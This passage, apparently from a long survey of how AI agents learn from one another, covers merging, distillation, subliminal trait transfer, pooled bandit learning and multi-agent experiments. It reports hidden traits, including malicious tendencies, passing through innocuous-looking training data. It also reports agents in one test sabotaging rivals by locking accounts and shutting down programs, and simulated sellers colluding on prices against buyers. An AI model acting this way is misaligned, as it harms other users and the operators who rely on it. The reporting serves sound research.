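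*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, is more positive about merging, including TIES-Merging. It reports that merged models can keep much of their source models' ability, most consistently when the models are similar in size, their tasks are related and the method handles conflicting changes. The two findings are compatible, because a merged model can keep several skills without being better overall than its best source. Merging therefore looks more useful to an operator for combining related skills in one model than for improving any of them.

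#### Distillation

Distillation passes behaviour between models with different architectures. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher model answer them, and trains the student to give the same answers. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn from all of them by reducing

$$-\sum_{y}p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(y\mid x)$$

where x is the prompt and y runs over the possible answers. A teacher that gives 70% to "lynx" and 25% to "cat" thus also teaches the student that the two look alike. A company's customers often receive only the answer, and training on that alone is behavioural cloning. Terms of service may forbid even this, as in the disputes between American and Chinese developers.

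A student can match its teacher's answers without learning the rule behind them. Suppose a developer has trained an image model to recognise cows without relying on the grass around them. If nearly all the pictures used for distillation show cows on grass, a student that looks only at the grass will give almost the same answers as its teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of removing such biases on four datasets, with models of five sizes. Ordinary distillation did not consistently preserve the correction, and in many cases the student relied more on misleading cues than its teacher did. The correction carried over best between models of similar size. Adding varied data, repeating the distillation and starting the student from the teacher's weights each helped, though the last requires both models to have the same architecture.

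#### Recorded experience

An agent's log includes its failures, which a set of demonstrations leaves out, so another agent that receives the log can also learn which actions to avoid. AlphaZero's learner trained on such records.

Many reinforcement learning methods assume that the learner chose the actions itself, so a log from another agent needs a correction. The usual one is to weight each action by

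$$\frac{\pi_{\text{receiver}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{recorder}}(a\mid s)}$$

If the recorder took an action 10% of the time and the receiver would take it 50% of the time, each record of that action counts five times. The correction becomes unreliable when the two policies differ a lot, because a few records of rare actions then carry nearly all the weight. It also can't account for actions the recorder never took, because there are no records of them to reweight.

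#### Written memory

A language-model agent may work out why a program crashes without any change to its weights, so copying the weights would not pass on what it learned. The agent can instead pass on its whole context, which the receiver has to read in full, or write its conclusion in a skill file. The file takes less compute to use, and an agent built on a different model can also read it. But if the file contains only the fix, the next agent may repeat the attempts that failed.

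### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Outputs can also carry more than anyone meant to copy. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can take on a teacher's traits from data that has nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. For wolves, it goes like this:

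1. A prompt instructs the teacher model to love wolves and think about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but properly formatted numbers.
4. The student, which is the same model without the wolf prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The experimenters ask for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

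Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting model matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by roughly Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by

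$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

The step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. A student with a different starting model responds differently to weight changes, so copying the numbers may not bring it closer to a liking for wolves. The calculation doesn't establish that the shift is large enough to affect behaviour. It is also only a guide to the wolf experiment, because the teacher there differs by a prompt rather than by its weights.

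A few tokens seem to carry much of the signal. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a biased prompt changed the probability of each token compared with neutral prompts. On average, the five most affected tokens in a sequence accounted for 67% of the total change when the trait was a preference for owls and 71% when it was a tendency to give malicious responses.

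Leaving out such tokens does not necessarily solve the problem. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) excluded from training the first token in each example where the teacher and the untrained student diverged. This reduced the measured trait from 2.0 to 1.1 with 10,000 examples, but only from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000.

Nief and colleagues nevertheless consider the effect fragile. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. With an adapter of rank 32, the 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9% when they tested without the system prompt used in training. A preference for dolphins did not transfer, and neither did any preference they tried with Llama 3.1.

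That is good evidence against treating subliminal learning as a general property of distillation, but it is limited reassurance for someone who distils a model. Training an adapter and then using the same system prompt is ordinary practice. The effect also grew more than fourfold between 10,000 and 60,000 examples, and Nief and colleagues trained on 10,000. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not disclose the training method, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies. Agents that share a starting model can merge weights and exchange adapters, but they are also the most exposed to hidden traits in each other's data.

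### How much of the objection stands

The objection is right about agents that share an architecture, an owner and a task. If one has learned something in its weights that the others lack, the owner should copy the weights or an adapter. Having the others watch it and work out its policy would take longer and lose some of what it knows.

In other cases, agents still need some form of social learning:

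- Agents with different architectures can learn from one another's outputs, logs and texts, but cannot use one another's weights directly.
- Agents with separate owners may have no access to weights at all. A company can sell its model's answers to a rival and still keep the parameters secret.
- Specialised agents need to take over one technique without becoming copies of the agent that found it. Adapters help only if the technique comes as a separate file, and merging may damage other skills.
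- Agents that learn in context have nothing new in their weights for others to copy.

In these cases, agents often copy files rather than actions they have observed. A skill file or a distillation dataset is still a product of another agent's behaviour, and the receiving agent still has to judge whether it suits its own task.

Direct copying also does not reduce the effort needed to discover something new. Rogers' model assumes that copying is effortless and exact, and his copiers still do not raise average success. Faster copying can make the problem worse if it leads more agents to stop searching. Hinton's copies avoid this because they all continue to gather experience. However, a trial marked only right or wrong gives them at most one bit of reward information, however many weights they then adjust. They can learn more by also predicting what they observe, as the novices in the Goal Cycle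 experiment did, but someone has to collect those observations too.

Identical copies may search less well than different agents. If ten copies are looking for the one setting that makes a machine work, and all of them try the setting that looks best, they learn no more from ten trials than from one. To avoid this, an operator has to give them different settings to try or make their choices partly random. Copies also make the same mistakes, so if they always give the same answer, a majority vote among them is no more reliable than one copy.

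## Why an operator would make its agents share

When one operator owns all the agents and pays for every trial, free riding stops being a problem. The operator does not care which agent searches, and an agent that copies a peer's result saves a second search. The operator only has to ask whether sharing saves more than it costs.

### What pooling saves in a bandit

Suppose ten agents each make 100,000 pulls on the same two arms. One arm pays 0.1 more than the other on average, but single payoffs vary widely around these averages (with a variance of 1). An agent therefore has to try the worse arm many times before it can be confident which one it is. In a long run, the best learners make about

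$$\frac{2\ln n}{\Delta^{2}}$$

such trials, where n is the number of pulls and Δ is the difference between the arms. For an agent on its own, this comes to about 2,300 trials that each lose 0.1, or 230 in total. Ten isolated agents lose about 2,300 between them. If every result goes into a common log at once, the ten behave like one learner with a million pulls. The logarithm of a million is only a fifth larger than that of 100,000, so the whole group loses about 276.

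| Ten agents with 100,000 pulls each | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Isolated | about 2,300 |
| Pooled at once | about 276 |
| Pooled after a delay of 100 rounds | up to about 376 |
| Pooled, but the other arm is better for half the agents | 50,000 |

The formula holds only for long runs. For 1,000 pulls it gives a loss of 138 per agent, but an agent that chose by coin toss each time would lose only 50.

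A short delay in sharing results adds little loss. If results arrive 100 rounds late, about 1,000 of them are still in transit at any time. At worst, all of these come from pulls of the worse arm that the agents would have avoided if they had already seen the results, which adds a loss of 100. A delay of about 2,000 rounds could cancel the whole gain from sharing.

Pooling saves about 2,000 over a million pulls in this example, so it stops being worthwhile if logging and reading a result costs more than 0.002 per pull. But agents don't have to report every pull. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) studies k players that together look for an arm within ε of the best. If the players communicate only once, they can learn √k times as fast as a single player, and in general no method with one round of communication does better. For ten agents,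 that is about 3.2 times as fast. Learning k times as fast takes communication that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Speed here is measured by the pulls needed to find a good arm, not by the reward lost on the way.

Duplicated search hardly matters here because payoffs are noisy. Ten agents that follow the same rule and read the same log will pull the same arm at the same moment, but each pull is still a new measurement. Repeats are wasted when a trial always gives the same result, as in the earlier example of searching for a machine's one working setting.

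Pooling does damage when agents wrongly assume they share a task. In the last row of the table, one arm is better for five agents and worse for the other five. Whichever arm a common rule favours, half the agents lose 0.1 on every pull. That is over twenty times the loss of isolated agents.

#### The cost of reading

A language-model agent's result may be a long text that each peer has to read, whereas a bandit result is a single number. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report on groups of Claude models, observes that passing on context takes agents about as much work as acting on it.

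Suppose a peer needs 10,000 tokens to read a report and 50,000 to redo the work behind it. Sending the report to everyone saves tokens only if more than one peer in five would otherwise have redone the work. An operator can lower this threshold by letting agents choose what to read. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes teams of language-model agents that run machine-learning experiments. The agents first see only a list of the shared files with their authors and dates, then open the ones they need.

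### Many slow agents or one fast one

The forum post based its case for many slow agents on cheap parallel hardware and on the overhead of switching between tasks.

In the bandit problem, ten agents that pool everything do about as well as one agent that pulls ten times as fast, but no better. The fast agent has every earlier result before its next pull and has no messages to send. So cheap parallel hardware is not in itself a reason to prefer many agents. However, if an operator can buy more processors but not faster ones, sharing lets the extra processors speed up learning.

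The argument about switching depends on whether the tasks can be done one at a time. Suppose the fast agent rotates among ten tasks, working on each for six minutes at a time, and needs two more minutes to pick up where it left off. Switching then takes a quarter of its time. If it can finish each task before starting the next, it switches only nine times and loses very little. The overhead is hard to avoid only if the tasks have to advance side by side, for example because each one involves waiting for someone's reply.

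When a language model switches between tasks, the main difficulty is that its context is full of other work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that a model that does five subtasks in a row carries the first four in memory while it works on the fifth. Separate agents also let an operator use more tokens on a problem than one context can usefully hold. Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of Claude, scored 90.2% higher than a single agent in an internal test at Anthropic, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI accepts that large gains require tasks that split into parts with little shared context. It believes most economically relevant tasks can be split this way, but calls the actual share an open problem.

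An operator can also keep contexts clean by running agents one after another instead of in parallel. In *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026), agents looked for cheap ways to send data between several cloud services. A single long-running agent did worst, with an average cost of $902. A chain of fresh agents did better, even though each received only the best code so far. Agents that also received their predecessors' written knowledge did best. In this case, the post was right that a crowded context is a burden, but part of the improvement came from starting with a fresh agent.

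Running agents in parallel still saves time, but the speed-up is smaller than the increase in hardware. When Gao and colleagues went from one graphics processor to four, the average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes to 4.4, a speed-up of 2.18 times. The agents' reasoning took as long as before, probably about three minutes judging by these times, so even unlimited processors would make the system only three or four times as fast as with one unless its scheduling also improved.

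### From shared episodes to shared training

Researchers have designed learning agents to share since at least 1993, when Ming Tan published experiments with simulated hunters chasing prey on a small grid. Tan compared independent hunters with hunters that shared what they saw, the episodes they had been through, or the policies they had learned. Sharing episodes or policies made learning faster but required the hunters to communicate.

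Language models can now share their work as text. In *Sharing is Caring* (2025), each model in a network answers training questions, publishes its answers, and then trains on a mixture of its own and other models' answers, after discarding those that carry no learning signal. A model that uses only its own answers is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), groups of agents upload finished research to a common server for other groups to search and build on.

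Whether sharing helps can depend on what the agents share. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) trained two different models on mathematics. When the models reused each other's raw attempts, the stronger one benefited for part of the training, but the weaker one was hindered and average accuracy fell. Sharing at the level of outcomes gave the best average result.

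### Agents that rewrite their own code

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, tested sharing between coding agents that improve themselves. Each agent consists of a language model and a program around it, with tools, prompts and a way of working. The model stays fixed between updates to the experiment's schedule, while the agents rewrite the program. One round works like this:

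1. The system picks two agents from an archive of all earlier ones. It favours agents that solve many tasks and, to a lesser extent, agents that solve different tasks from the rest.
2. It collects four things from each: its past code changes, its attempt at a task it failed, the full log of that attempt, and the test result.
3. Both agents receive everything that the system collected from either of them.
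4. A language model studies this material and suggests improvements, and each agent then changes its own program.
5. The two new agents take the tests and join the archive if they work.

The comparison system followed the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier method in which one parent at a time produces one new agent and has access only to its own records. Weng and colleagues ran it for twice as many rounds, so that both methods produced the same number of agents.

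On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from software projects, the best agent solved 71.0% with pooling and 56.7% without. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%.

The records of the two runs suggest that pooling spread useful discoveries. Weng and colleagues identified nine important changes to the agents' tools. The best agent with pooling had eight of them, while the best agent without it had five. The isolated lineages had also discovered the other four, but those changes never reached the best agent. In a separate test, the experimenters damaged an agent's program. The agent repaired itself in 1.4 rounds on average beside a healthy peer and in 5 without one.

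The size of the gain is uncertain. The two methods had similar estimated costs, about $13,000 each on SWE-bench, but Weng and colleagues give no token counts or error bars. They also do not say how many times they ran each method, so the main comparison may rest on one run of each. They did not test their way of choosing parents without the pooling, so some of the gain could come from better parents.

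The scores may not refer to the same set of tasks. To save money, the experimenters tested most agents on 60 tasks and only the best on the full set of 500. Of these two set sizes, a score of 56.7% is possible only with 60 tasks (34 solved), and 71.0% only with 500 (355 solved).

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that found faulty tests and evidence that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. These flaws affect both methods, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the difference between the methods. The Polyglot result does not depend on this benchmark.

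### Other comparisons with isolated agents

A good control leaves an agent's own memory in place and removes only what comes from others. *OpenKAGE* (2026) describes such a control, in which agents keep their private records but lose access to shared records and to each other's skills.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *XferAgent* in October. Their agents turn each completed task into a short lesson about what worked or failed. Each agent keeps a detailed version for itself and adds a second version, without the original task and answer, to a shared collection. Before a new task, an agent retrieves relevant lessons from its own collection and the shared one, favouring those used in earlier tasks that went well.

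On 301 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web searches and other tools, agents built on the model GPT-5.6 Luna had these results:

| Lessons available | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| The agent's own | 46.8% |
| The shared collection | 50.8% |
| Both | 52.2% |

Li and colleagues found that removing the shared lessons lowered the score by 5.3 percentage points, while removing the agent's own lowered it by 1.3. These figures suggest that the shared lessons contribute more, although Li and colleagues write the opposite. The 5.3-point drop amounts to 16 questions, with a standard error of about 12 if the mistakes in the two conditions are independent, so chance could explain much of it.

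How well the system selects lessons seems to matter as much as access to them. When XferAgent ignored how earlier tasks had gone, its score fell back to 48.2%, the same as with no lessons. With this model, agents using any of five other memory systems did worse than agents without memory. XferAgent also came first on household tasks in a text-based simulation and on short programming problems. These were single runs, and in programming it led agents without memory by only two problems out of 60.

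In a further test, the score on 60 new questions rose from 40.4% with lessons from two agents to 55.0% with lessons from eight. The larger group had also made four times as many practice attempts. For an operator that already has eight working agents, this gain is the benefit of pooling, but it doesn't show that eight agents learn better than two given the same amount of practice. The eight also duplicated work, because each drew 20 questions at random from the same 105. Their 160 attempts should have covered only about 86 different questions.

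#### Research teams

Gao and colleagues compared their full team of research agents with the same number of agents working in isolation. Both groups had the same computing budget for experiments.

| Task | Isolated agents | Sharing team |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring which cells communicate (odds ratio) | 0.435 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (correlation) | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Predicting a drug's risk to the heart (ranking accuracy) | 0.853 | 0.867 |
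| Training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9777 |

The team did better on all four tasks, but its advantage on the heart-risk task disappeared over three runs, where it averaged 0.853, the same as the isolated agents. The language-model result is more convincing because the difference is more than five times the usual variation between the team's runs. The comparison also leaves out the tokens agents use for discussion, and Gao and colleagues say their system is not designed to save tokens.

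Discussion reduced the number of experiments needed. When agents could see one another's results but not comment on them, different teams tried overlapping ranges of settings and needed about 1.85 times as many experiments to reach a similar result.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. Every agent builds on the best program so far, so one lucky measurement can mislead them all. The system therefore accepts an improvement at once only if it exceeds twice the normal noise, and repeats the experiment for smaller improvements. Under simple assumptions about the noise, a change that makes no difference would still be accepted about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if the system accepted every apparent gain.

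Gao and colleagues tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, and the largest team did not do best on any of them. On one protein task, 2 agents reached a correlation of 0.874, while 14 reached only 0.506.

Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *CORAL* that four agents with a shared memory beat the best of four independent agents on all three tasks they compared. One task was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The sharing team got it down to 1,103 cycles, while a single agent reached 1,350. Attempts that started from another agent's code set a new record 17% of the time, which implies a rate of about 4.5% for the rest. Some of this difference may come from timing, since agents are likely to switch to a peer's code just after the peer has made progress.

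Qu and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come only from additional computing. However, the team of agents tested 596 programs, while the single agent tested 56. If the four independent agents each stopped at about the same point as the single agent, they tested only about 224 programs in total, and their comparison with the team did not hold computing equal. Still, an agent that gets stuck early might gain little from more attempts.

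### Forty-five agents with a forum

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger test. It gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

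| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

About half of the 266 flaws behind this apparent threefold saving lay outside the core directories where the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The agents with a forum could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, so the rest of the advantage may come from this freedom rather than from sharing. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to let 45 agents search freely without a forum.

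Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the independent agents found nine that the larger group missed. An operator that wants to miss as few flaws as possible has a reason to use both methods. The forum looks better for an operator that only wants to find more flaws, because the group was still finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. At that rate, another 6.5 million tokens would have uncovered about 64 more.

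The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaws, but they did not depend on one another's work. If one missed a flaw, the others could carry on as before.

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game, where one agent's code has to fit with another's. Every model produced poor games. Agents using two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, made hundreds of conflicting changes that never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

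Agents with the same operator can still work against each other if their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program, each into a different language, without telling any of them about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another, for instance by locking accounts and running scripts that shut down competing programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved.

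#### Agents that make the same choice

Agents built on the same model often behave almost identically. When 30 of them started on the game at the same time, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive on its own. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

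When agents make similar choices, an operator that pays for many of them may get far fewer different attempts than it expects. Similar choices can also overload a shared resource. When agents had to share a limited system for running jobs and had no other way to coordinate, many of them wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

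In a simulated market, three to eight sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they copied each other's prices to the penny from a public list. Imitation served each seller's own goal of making a profit, but at the expense of buyers.

#### Facts that stay private

Agents that can communicate do not necessarily pool what they know. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favored the right one.

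A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups using Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of cases, but groups using the other models were right in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. People make the same mistake, because discussion tends to settle on what everyone already knows.

Trusting peers more would not solve the problem, since some reports are false. In another test, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have noticed the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

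If the facts fit into one context, an operator can avoid much of the loss by having agents write down what they know and giving the whole record to one agent to decide. If they don't, the operator has to choose which facts to pass on, and a fact that only one agent has noticed may look unimportant until someone combines it with the others.

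## What language-model agents do when copying is optional

Agents with a single operator often share their work because the operator built sharing into the system. Agents that work for different users have to decide for themselves whether to look at a peer's work, and looking takes computation they could use for their own search. In September 2026, Jha and colleagues published two experiments that gave language models this choice. The models often copied good options, but populations that could copy did not clearly outperform populations that couldn't.

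### One budget for searching, copying and acting

Each agent has its own tasks and earns reward only for those. Nobody tells it to cooperate or to try something different from its peers. In every round, it first chooses whether to search for a better option alone, look at what one peer used in the previous round and how well that went, or skip learning. Then it picks an option it knows and uses it.

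All of this, including the agent's reasoning about whether to look and at whom, uses tokens from a single allowance. In the tournaments of social-learning strategies, observing always took one round, but here it uses more tokens the longer the agent deliberates. An agent that deliberates too long may have too few tokens left to act, and then it earns nothing for that round.

To test whether peers help, Jha and colleagues use the matched-cost comparison described earlier, ΔJ(C). They set the common cost C to the smaller of the two populations' final token totals. This compares the populations only at that cost and leaves out the reward each collected before reaching it, so they also report total reward.

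They measure efficiency separately, as reward over the whole run per token spent by the average agent:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{t}J_t}{C_T/N}$$

Here J is the average expected reward in a round, and C is the total number of tokens all N agents have used by the end. A population can raise this ratio just by stopping early. Jha and colleagues give the example of a student who works alone and scores 80% after five hours and 82% after ten. Another student learns from a friend and stops after five hours with 80%. The second student gets almost twice as many marks per hour, but only because they stopped sooner, since both had 80% after five hours.

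### Ten agents and 25 arms

The first experiment was the bandit introduced earlier, in which ten agents played the same 25 arms for 100 rounds. The arms' average payoffs followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the best of the 25 was worth about 3.8 on average. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round and could not save any for later.

As a yardstick, the experimenters used their hand-written agents, which follow the upper confidence bound rule without a language model. In its standard form, the rule gives each arm the score

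$$\bar{x}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where x̄ is the arm's average payoff so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and t is the current round. Suppose that in round 50 an agent has tried arm A 20 times, with an average of 2, and arm B twice, with an average of 1. A scores 2.63 and B scores 2.98, so the agent pulls B. If B pays 1 again, its score drops to 2.62, just below A's, and the agent goes back to A.

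In the social version, a source's score depends on the payoffs it has reported, so an agent favours successful peers but occasionally checks the others. Social agents earned about 26 more than solo agents over the run (standard error 2.9), mainly because they found good arms sooner. By round 100, solo agents were earning 0.25 less per pull than the best arm would have paid, and social agents 0.11 less. The advantage persisted when payoffs changed every 25 rounds and weakened only when they changed every 10. Neither version uses any tokens, so the two are also matched on token use.

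The language models did not repeat this success. The first row of the table is calculated from the published differences, and figures after ± are standard errors.

| | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per round without peers | about 1.9 | about 1.25 | about 3.0 |
| Change in total reward with peers | +1.5% | +4.0% | −20.7% |
| Change in reward per round at matched cost | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +0.37 ± 0.34 | −1.24 ± 0.45 |
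| Change in reward per token | −30% | −42% | −52% |

The fall in reward per token for GPT-OSS-20B is the only statistically significant change in the table after correction for multiple comparisons. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much reward with peers as without, but mostly used more tokens.

This is weak evidence that peers did not help Qwen or Ministral. By Jha and colleagues' formula, the smallest effect on total reward that an experiment of this size can reliably detect is about 65 for Qwen and 87 for Ministral. The hand-written social agents gained only 26, so either model could have gained as much and the effect would have been too small for the experiment to detect reliably. GPT-OSS-20B shows stronger signs of harm, since its shortfall at matched cost would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison.

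As described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B's agents copied good arms but tried far fewer different ones. Qwen's agents ran out of tokens more often when they had peers, completing a pull in 81.0% of rounds, compared with 98.1% without peers. Their total reward hardly changed, so each completed pull must have brought in about 23% more. Peers may therefore have led Qwen's agents to better arms, but the tokens spent deciding whether to copy may have cancelled the benefit.

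#### Two attempted repairs

Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem, treating solo and social populations alike:

- Protected execution reserves half of an agent's tokens for the pull.
- Independent search blocks observation in a random 15% of cases and makes the agent pull an arm it has neither tried nor seen, if any are left.

Both repairs had their intended effect. The first raised the share of rounds in which Qwen's social agents completed a pull by about 20 percentage points, and the second led GPT-OSS-20B's social agents to use a wider range of arms. Neither made social populations reliably outperform solo populations given the same repair. With protected tokens, Qwen and Ministral did slightly better with peers than without, but GPT-OSS-20B still did worse with peers.

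The second repair, forced search, raised the reward of Ministral's solo agents by 1.03 per round, a large gain for a model that had earned only about 1.25 per round alone in the main runs. These agents had been exploring far too little, even though they had nobody to copy and could not leave the search to others. Social agents gained only 0.33 per round, and the share of rounds in which they completed a pull fell by 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for solo agents.

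The experimenters tested the two repairs separately. Forced search made it harder for agents to finish a pull, and protected tokens made it easier, so combining them might have worked better than either alone.

#### Two variations

When the supply of arms was unlimited, populations of all three models again discovered fewer arms on their own if they could see peers. GPT-OSS-20B still earned 0.82 ± 0.47 more per round with peers than without. This gain is uncertain, and it almost vanished when payoffs changed every 25 rounds, but it suggests that less variety may not always mean less reward in the short run.

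The other variation was a scheduling task in which agents used one of eight written procedures to choose among 16 jobs with deadlines. At first, social agents could get better procedures from peers, while solo agents had to keep the one they started with. The social agents did better, but most of their advantage disappeared once solo agents could also get any of the eight. Copying can look valuable simply because the comparison group has no other way to get the same information.

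In the same task, the experimenters used a simple hand-written rule to choose the procedure, so the language model only had to carry it out. Reward rose in five of the six combinations of model and access to peers. The rule probably produced better choices than the models did, although it also saved the tokens they would have used to choose.

### Agents that revise and copy skill files

In the second experiment, agents worked with skill files, which they could improve, unlike a bandit's arms. The skills were for IFBench, a test in which each answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. Jha and colleagues ran six populations of five agents in each condition, using the models GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill, re-evaluate one, copy the skill a peer had just used, or leave its collection unchanged. A program called OpenEvolve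 produced the revisions and scored them on 100 training examples. The experimenters then measured how often the agents' chosen skills satisfied every constraint on 200 other examples.

The table compares populations that could copy with populations that could not. Accuracy is in percentage points.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent observing a peer | 36% | 8% |
| Accuracy averaged over the run | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
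| Final accuracy | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
| Accuracy at matched cost | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Tokens spent on learning | −17.3 ± 2.1 million | −1.7 ± 3.3 million |

Neither difference at matched cost is statistically significant. In earlier tests, revising skills alone had raised each model's accuracy by about 6 points. Adapting the formula for the smallest detectable effect to six populations suggests that the matched-cost comparison could reliably detect gains as small as about 1.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.9 points for GLM. It could therefore have missed a modest but useful benefit for GLM.

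Agents also had less to gain from their peers than they would in a bandit problem, where each pull of an arm gives a new measurement that others can use. Here all agents learned from the same 100 examples, so copying a skill gave an agent the results of a peer's search but no new data.

GPT-OSS-120B saved about a third of its learning tokens because its agents often copied instead of revising. Part of this saving comes from the experiment's design, since every new revision had to go through all 100 training examples, while a copied skill came with its score. GLM copied much less. Its social populations seemed to improve sooner than its solo agents, but the solo agents had almost caught up by the end. The social populations also started slightly ahead. Subtracting that head start leaves an average advantage of 1.03 ± 0.75 points, so it is uncertain whether peers helped GLM learn faster.

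#### Many revisions from few beginnings

Agents did build on one another's work. In GPT-OSS-120B's populations, 83% of the final skills had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. The standard error of 16.7 points implies that this was true of every final skill in five populations and none in the sixth. For GLM, the share was 57%.

But the chains of revisions were no longer than those of agents working alone. GPT-OSS-120B's final skills were 3.5 revisions from the starting file with peers and 3.7 without. For GLM, the figures were 5.6 and 5.7.

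Copying mainly reduced the number of independent starting points. Among five solo agents, nearly every final skill descended from a different first revision. With peers, the five final skills descended from an average of one first revision in a GPT-OSS-120B population and 2.3 in a GLM population. Nearly all the progress in these populations built on one or two early discoveries, and agents had largely dropped the alternatives by the end.

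#### When to copy

GLM's agents made about four observations each, mostly early in the run. To test whether early copying was an advantage, Jha and colleagues gave every agent four observations, either all in the first ten rounds or one in each quarter of the run. Agents still chose whom to copy and which skill to use.

With spaced observations, GLM's final accuracy was 2.42 ± 0.46 points higher than with early ones and 3.00 ± 1.13 points higher than without peers. GPT-OSS-120B also did better with spaced observations, but the margin could be due to chance. Spacing may help because peers need time to produce something worth copying. In GLM's populations, 96% of the skills that agents copied on the spaced schedule differed from the file everyone started with, compared with 79% on the early schedule.

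When GLM's agents chose their own timing, they finished only 0.95 points above solo agents with almost the same number of observations. A fixed schedule that ignored what the peers were doing therefore seems to have worked better, although the margins of error are wide.

#### Simple rules for copying

Jha and colleagues also used rules, instead of the language models, to make these decisions. In each round, one rule used upper confidence bounds to choose between revising and copying a particular peer, and another chose at random. For comparison, they ran OpenEvolve separately for each agent, without peers.

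Agents under both rules used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than the comparison group, and final accuracy stayed within about one point. If the random rule was equally likely to pick an agent's own search or any one of its four peers, the agent copied in four rounds out of five, which would account for nearly the whole saving. Most of the comparison group's search apparently added little to accuracy.

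At matched cost, both rules scored 0.6 to 3.3 points higher than solo search with both models. Only GLM's gain with the random rule (1.56 ± 0.36 points) was statistically significant, and Jha and colleagues did not correct that test for multiple comparisons. This is the experiment's best evidence that copying can be effective as well as cheap.

Choosing peers by their scores had no clear advantage over choosing at random. Under the score-based rule, the best skills spread so widely that peers' training scores typically differed by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Training scores were also a poor guide to quality. GPT-OSS-120B's social agents improved by 9 points on the training constraints but only 2 points on the held-out ones, though part of this gap may be due to different token limits.

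When the language models chose for themselves, they mostly looked at the first peers on the list, whose scores were no better than the others'. The peers always appeared in the same order, so the experiment can't separate a preference for particular peers from an effect of position. Jha and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with several others:

- They tested only three models in the bandit and two on a single benchmark.
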